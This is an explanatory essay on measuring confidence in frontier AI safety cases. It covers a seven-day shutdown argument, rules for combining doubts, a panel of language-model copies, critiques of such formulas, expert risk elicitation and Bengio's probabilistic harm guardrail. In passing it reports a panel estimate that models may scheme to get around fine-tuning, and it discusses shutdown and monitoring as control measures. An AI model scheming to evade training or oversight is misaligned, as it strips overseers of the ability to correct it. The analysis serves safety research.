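AI companies mostly rate risk in words, so a reader has no figure for the chance that a rating is wrong. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to produce such a figure for the claim that deploying a certain AI model "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk".

### Adding up the doubts

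They started from a published template for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The template is an *inability argument*, meaning an argument that the model is safe because it lacks the skill to do serious harm. Its main claim depends on two others: that the model would not help attackers who use known methods, even with its safeguards removed, and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack.

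They assessed the argument using *Assurance 2.0*, a method by the computer scientist John Rushby and Robin Bloomfield, who also worked on confidence in shutdown software. Developers first write an argument in which every claim follows logically from the claims below it. Reviewers then look for *defeaters*, specific reasons to doubt a step. The developers must answer each defeater or show that the risk it leaves is acceptable before anyone assigns probabilities.

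Nobody can test a model for kinds of attack that don't exist yet, so the example argument relies on switching the model off within seven days of a new kind of attack appearing. It claims that staff can detect the attack in one day, revise the safety case in five days and take the model offline in one day. Each claim has its own evidence, plus a *side-claim* that the evidence is relevant. For example, a successful shutdown drill is good evidence only if the drill resembles a real emergency. One defeater of that side-claim is that staff may not follow the procedure under pressure. A last side-claim, that the three tasks follow one another without delay, brings the fragment to seven parts.

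Assurance 2.0 offered two rules for combining confidence in the parts. The *product* rule multiplies the confidences together, which is correct if the parts fail independently. The *sum of doubts* rule adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from 1. If every part has the same confidence p, then 95% confidence in the seven-day claim requires

sum of doubts: 1 − 7 × (1 − p) = 0.95, so p = 0.9929

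product: p⁷ = 0.95, so p = 0.9927

Under either rule, assessors must be about 99.3% sure of each part. The table shows what happens with other values.

| Confidence in each of seven parts | Sum of doubts | Product | If all seven could only fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 48% | 90% |
| 95% | 65% | 70% | 95% |
| 99% | 93% | 93% | 99% |
| 99.3% | 95% | 95% | 99.3% |

The sum of doubts doesn't assume independent claims, although Barrett and colleagues write that it does. Food safety assessors use the same rule to combine bounds whose errors may be related in any way. The rule gives the lowest confidence consistent with the figures for the parts, and the last column gives the highest. The correct confidence for this fragment could be well above the product, because the same team and budget may be responsible for all three tasks, in which case a shortage of money would cause several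 failures at once.

The rules are also harsh on this fragment because the seven-day limit can hold even if one task runs late, although meeting every deadline guarantees it. If staff take two days to detect an attack but only three to revise the safety case, they still have two days left for the shutdown.

Even with some allowance for this, 99.3% is a very high level of confidence to require. One of the parts is a forecast of what a company's executives would do if a shutdown was about to cost them a lot of money. Barrett and colleagues expect it to be very hard to reach such confidence about uncertain future events. The fragment is also only a small piece of the full argument. If the whole safety case had 70 parts of equal strength, each would need about 99.93% confidence.

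They suggest two ways to ease the problem. Developers could support a claim with several different arguments, as engineers did for Sizewell B's software. Developers could also include a probability in the claim, for example that the chance of losses above a certain sum is at most some percentage. This weaker claim would be easier to believe, but somebody would still have to say how sure they were of it.

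### A panel of language models

The rules need a probability for each part, and Barrett and colleagues tried getting these from language models instead of people. They adapted the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again. For experts, they used 50 copies of one OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, and told them to play 40 different roles, such as an economist or a policy analyst. The copies answered for up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of their answers fell below 10 percentage points. The final figure was an average that gave more weight to copies whose answers changed less between rounds.

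As a check, the panel answered 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose answers were already known but which had appeared after the model's training data ended. The panel gave less extreme probabilities than the Metaculus forecasters and was better calibrated on these questions. The copies also tended to disagree more on questions the panel got wrong, although this result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053).

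Good calibration alone is a weak test. If 40% of the events happened, a panel that answered "40%" to every question would be perfectly calibrated but useless. As with tests of human experts, 100 questions are also too few to support the confidence the safety case requires. To support 99.3%, the panel would need about 430 correct answers in a row on claims to which it assigned that much confidence.

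Barrett and colleagues then asked the panel how likely various defeaters were to be valid. It gave 71% to the worry that cyber risks may outpace monitoring and 67% to the worry that developers have reasons not to shut a model down. It gave 19% to the possibility that models scheme to get around fine-tuning. When they ran the whole process ten times, the answers varied by only 4 to 7 percentage points (one standard deviation). They count this consistency as an advantage over human experts, who can differ widely. But copies of one model share its training and probably many of its mistakes, so they can agree closely on a wrong answer. (The high figures don't condemn the safety case, because developers would be expected to fix most of these problems before relying on it.)

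For the Metaculus questions, they also put a 95% interval around each of the panel's probabilities by treating every estimate as if it came from ten observations. With a flat starting distribution, an estimate of 70% gets an interval from about 39% to 89%. With 100 observations, the interval would run from about 60% to 78%. The panel's answers don't show which number of observations is right, so the 5% chance that an interval misses the true value is an assumption.

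### Whether to trust the arithmetic

Engineers had been proposing formulas for confidence in safety cases since the 1990s. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, reviewed twelve of them for NASA. Most came with a worked example that gave a plausible answer, but ten of the twelve had no empirical test. Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce the examples, then changed the inputs to see whether the answers stayed plausible. For nine of the formulas, they found a case where the answer was implausible.

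In one example, a system is safe if its designers have eliminated every hazard on a list. This makes sense only if the list is complete. Changing the confidence in the list from nearly certain to nearly zero ought to destroy confidence in the system, but under one of the techniques it hardly mattered:

| Confidence that the list is complete | Confidence in safety, criticised technique | Confidence in safety, by multiplication |
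|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 90.0% | 89.9% |
| 85% | 89.5% | 76.5% |
| 0.01% | 86.4% | 0.009% |

The last column comes from *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, where Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) multiply confidence in the hazards by confidence in the list. They add that under Assurance 2.0, reviewers would reject an argument with such a doubtful premise before anyone calculated the bottom row.

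Most of Bloomfield and Rushby's reply to the NASA review takes this form. Another example in the review has 20 supporting claims, 19 strong and one very weak. Many formulas still give the conclusion a high score because the strong claims outnumber the weak one. Bloomfield and Rushby answer that reviewers would have noticed the weak claim when they checked the argument's logic.

That is convincing for a claim that is obviously false, but less so for one that is merely doubtful. Suppose that reviewers accept 19 claims at 99% and one at 60%. An equally weighted average gives 97%, but if the conclusion needs all 20 to be true, nobody can be more than 60% sure of it. Bloomfield and Rushby say that the numbers help reviewers find claims that are accepted but weaker than the rest, but for that a reviewer has to look at the individual figures and not just the overall figure.

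The critics also showed that an average depends on how the author divides up the argument. Two claims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%, but splitting the first into ten smaller claims, each still at 95%, raises the average to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this contrived, since a tenth of a test campaign deserves less confidence than the whole. That is true, but the formula does not lower the figures automatically, so assessors have to remember to do it when they split a claim.

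The sum of doubts and the product have the opposite fault, since an author can raise the confidence figure by leaving out part of the argument. With seven parts at 99.3% each, dropping one raises the product from 95.2% to 95.9%, though the argument now has a gap. Bloomfield and Rushby, who invented the method, had already warned in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024) that the absolute values "carry little significance" and were meant for comparing arguments. In August 2025, six months after Barrett and colleagues published their results, Bloomfield and Rushby added a note saying that they no longer recommended either rule for general use.

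Their new method depends on why an argument has several supporting claims. If the claims cover separate sets of concerns, the method uses a weighted average. If two claims address the same concerns in different ways, as testing and automatic analysis of a program's code might, confidence in the conclusion can be higher than confidence in either claim. The old rules still apply in special cases. They seem roughly right for the seven-day argument, since shutting down quickly doesn't help if nobody has noticed the attack. The new method therefore doesn't lower the 99.3% much.

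Bloomfield and Rushby have a further safeguard, which is to ask how much the evidence contributed. An assessor may be very sure of a claim because she was already sure before she saw any evidence. One measure of the difference, which goes back to the economist John Maynard Keynes, is

log₁₀ [P(claim | evidence) / P(claim)]

An assessor whose confidence rises from 50% to 90% scores 0.26, which Bloomfield and Rushby call "rather lukewarm". One whose confidence rises from 98% to 99.3% scores 0.006. The second assessor meets Barrett and colleagues' target for a part of the argument, but a reviewer would want to know why she was already 98% confident.

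Graydon and Holloway mainly asked for controlled experiments or historical studies, and none of this provides them. A formula can give sensible results on every example and still assign 95% confidence to claims that turn out false a third of the time. Practitioners seem to share the doubt. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work on safety cases, 13 of whom had a negative view of quantitative methods and one a positive view.

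Bloomfield and Rushby argue for using numbers, citing the American invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs, where officials read different meanings into the phrase "fair chance". They concede that numbers can also do harm. Before the Challenger space shuttle disaster, managers relied on calculated risks while engineers had serious worries about seals in cold weather. Bloomfield and Rushby propose that, after reviewers have accepted an argument's logic, confidence figures be used to compare it with other arguments and decide where more work is worthwhile. They also suggest putting the figure into the formula that Ord and colleagues applied to colliders, which also needs an estimate of the risk if the argument is wrong.

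### OpenAI's safety cases

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. In a passage quoted in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (The Indian Express), the company calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" that it is building towards. It says they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity. The guidelines cover training, not a model's later use inside or outside the company.

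Bloomfield and Rushby explain that aviation regulators can accept a claim of one critical failure in a billion flight hours, which testing can't confirm, because engineers understand the aircraft's systems almost completely and so have good reason to be confident before testing starts. AI developers don't understand their models that well, so they have to get more of their confidence from tests and monitoring.

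By November, OpenAI was saying that it had introduced safety cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that safety cases and other requirements slow releases but give the company "greater confidence to safely move forward". In another post, OpenAI wrote that "confidence in safety must increasingly set the pace of AI progress".

"Greater confidence" could mean a rise from 50% to 60% or from 99% to 99.9%. Confidence can set the pace only if the company stops when it falls below some level, and outsiders can check that the company did so only if that level is public. Some of the September guidelines would be easier to put into numbers than a whole safety case. For example, OpenAI recommends live monitoring with "high recall", meaning that it catches most bad behaviour. A developer could measure recall with planted examples, as with hidden abilities, and publish the result.

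### Asking experts for the inputs to a risk model

An analyst can model how harm would happen instead of judging an argument, and ask experts for the missing numbers. Malcolm Murray and colleagues at SaferAI tried this in a 2025 pilot study. They showed experts information from Cybench, a set of hacking exercises used to test AI models, and asked them to estimate probabilities in a cyberattack scenario. A test score measures what an AI model can do, and the experts had to judge what that would mean for the risk.

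Later that year SaferAI published nine larger models of cyberattacks. Each divides an attack into steps and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. Some estimates came from human experts in a Delphi study, and others from language models simulating experts. SaferAI then combined the estimates using Monte Carlo simulation, as reactor analysts have done since the 1970s.

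The output of such a model is a distribution, so an analyst can calculate a miss probability from it for any bound. That probability reflects the experts' overprecision, and multiplying several factors makes the problem worse. Suppose a model multiplies four independent factors, and the experts are 90% confident that each of their estimates is within a factor of 3 of the true value. If the errors are lognormal, the combined 90% interval runs from a ninth of the median to nine times the median. If the experts were overprecise and should have given a factor of 9 for each input, the chance that the true value is above the model's upper limit is about 20% instead of 5%, and the expected harm is about 15 times the model's estimate.

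In a study on biological risk published in July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.5% on the assumption that AI models could match a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. It fell to 0.4% if the models also had stronger safeguards and orders for synthetic DNA had to be screened.

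These are medians of single probabilities. An expert who answers "1.5%" has given no range, so we can't ask how likely the true value is to fall outside one. The differences between experts show how much they disagree, but a group can agree closely and be wrong. This happened in the same study, where most of the experts did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but the institute and its partners concluded that a model had already done so by the spring of 2025. That error was about the speed of AI progress and doesn't show that 1.5% is too low. But it does mean that the experts' estimates for a future condition applied to the present several years sooner than most of them expected.

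Using the median also matters when experts disagree widely. If five experts say 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 2% and 10%, the median is 0.3% and the mean is about 2.5%. The median would stay at 0.3% even if the most worried expert said 90%. This protects the result from one eccentric answer, but it discards the high estimates that contribute most to expected risk.

In an earlier project by the institute, 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics discussed the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. After weeks of discussion, the median in the worried group had moved from 25% to 20%, and the median among the sceptics from 0.1% to 0.12%. The average of the two final figures is about 10%. The square root of their product, the rule that the Lewis group objected to in the *Reactor Safety Study*, is about 1.5%. Reporting only a pooled number would hide the disagreement, so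 it would be better to report both groups' figures and the weight given to each.

### A bound that comes with its own probability

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues sought a guardrail that would check each action an AI proposes and block it if the probability of harm might be too high. Nobody knows the true probability of harm, so they looked for an upper bound on it that holds with a stated probability.

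A simplified version of their argument begins with a list of theories about how the world works. Each theory has a starting weight, and each gives a probability that the proposed action will cause harm. As observations come in, Bayes' rule moves weight towards the theories that predicted them well. The true theory may lose weight for a while through bad luck, but it is unlikely to lose very much. For any small number δ, there is at least a 1 − δ probability that at all times

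weight of the true theory ≥ δ × its starting weight

To see why, take δ = 0.05. The true theory can fall below a twentieth of its starting weight only if the observations are more than 20 times as likely under the weighted average of all the theories as under the true one. Because the observations follow the true theory's probabilities, the chance that this ever happens is at most 1 in 20.

The guardrail can therefore ignore every theory whose weight has fallen below the limit. It doesn't know which of the remaining theories is true, so it uses the one that predicts the most harm. With four theories that started with equal weights of 25%, the result might look like this:

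| Theory | Weight after the observations | Probability of harm from the action |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1 in 100,000 |
| B | 8% | 1 in 1,000 |
| C | 1.6% | 1 in 50 |
| D | 0.4% | 1 in 2 |

For 95% confidence the limit is 0.05 × 25%, or 1.25%, which removes theory D and gives a bound of 1 in 50. For 99% confidence the limit is 0.25%, so D stays in and the bound is 1 in 2. The expected risk is the weighted average of all four predictions, about 1 in 400, but it is only as accurate as the starting weights. The bound depends much less on those weights, since it holds as long as the true theory is on the list and started with a weight of at least 25%.

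The 5% miss probability is proved, not guessed, but it covers only the chance that the observations are misleading. It leaves out the chance that the true theory was never on the list. If that chance is 20%, the bound could fail up to 24% of the time (1 − 0.95 × 0.8), and the proof gives no way to judge whether 20% is reasonable. The collider safety report has the same problem.

More observations don't necessarily reveal that the true theory is missing from the list. Suppose an AI system fails on 1 in 10,000 ordinary requests but on half of all requests of some unusual kind. The list has only two theories, that the system fails on 1 in 10,000 requests of every kind or that it fails on 1 in 100. After 10,000 ordinary requests and one failure, nearly all the weight is on the first theory. The guardrail then gives a bound of 1 in 10,000 on the probability of failure for an unusual request, but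 the true probability is 1 in 2, which is 5,000 times as high.

A longer list of theories is more likely to include the true one, but it weakens the bound. With 1,000 theories of equal starting weight, the limit for 95% confidence falls to 1 in 20,000. Any theory that keeps at least that much weight and predicts disaster is then enough to block the action, so a guardrail with a long list may block nearly everything. The designer also has to define harm correctly and calculate the weights. For a rich set of theories, that calculation is impractical without approximations, which introduce their own errors. Bengio and colleagues treat excessive caution and the difficulty of the calculation as open problems.

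Bengio continued with the idea in 2025, when he and others proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals. It could also act as a guardrail for other AI systems by estimating the probability that their actions cause harm. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to work on it. The Scientist AI would generate its own theories instead of choosing from a fixed list. That should make it less likely to miss the true theory, but it doesn't give the probability that the system will still miss it.

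Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel had started from the missing-theory problem in 2020. In their *infra-Bayesianism*, a form of imprecise probability, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, so it can describe some features of the world and leave the rest open. The list of hypotheses then needs to include a correct partial description rather than a complete one, which is much easier to believe. But the system has to plan for the worst case in everything the description leaves open, and somebody still has to judge how likely it is that at least one of the partial descriptions is correct.
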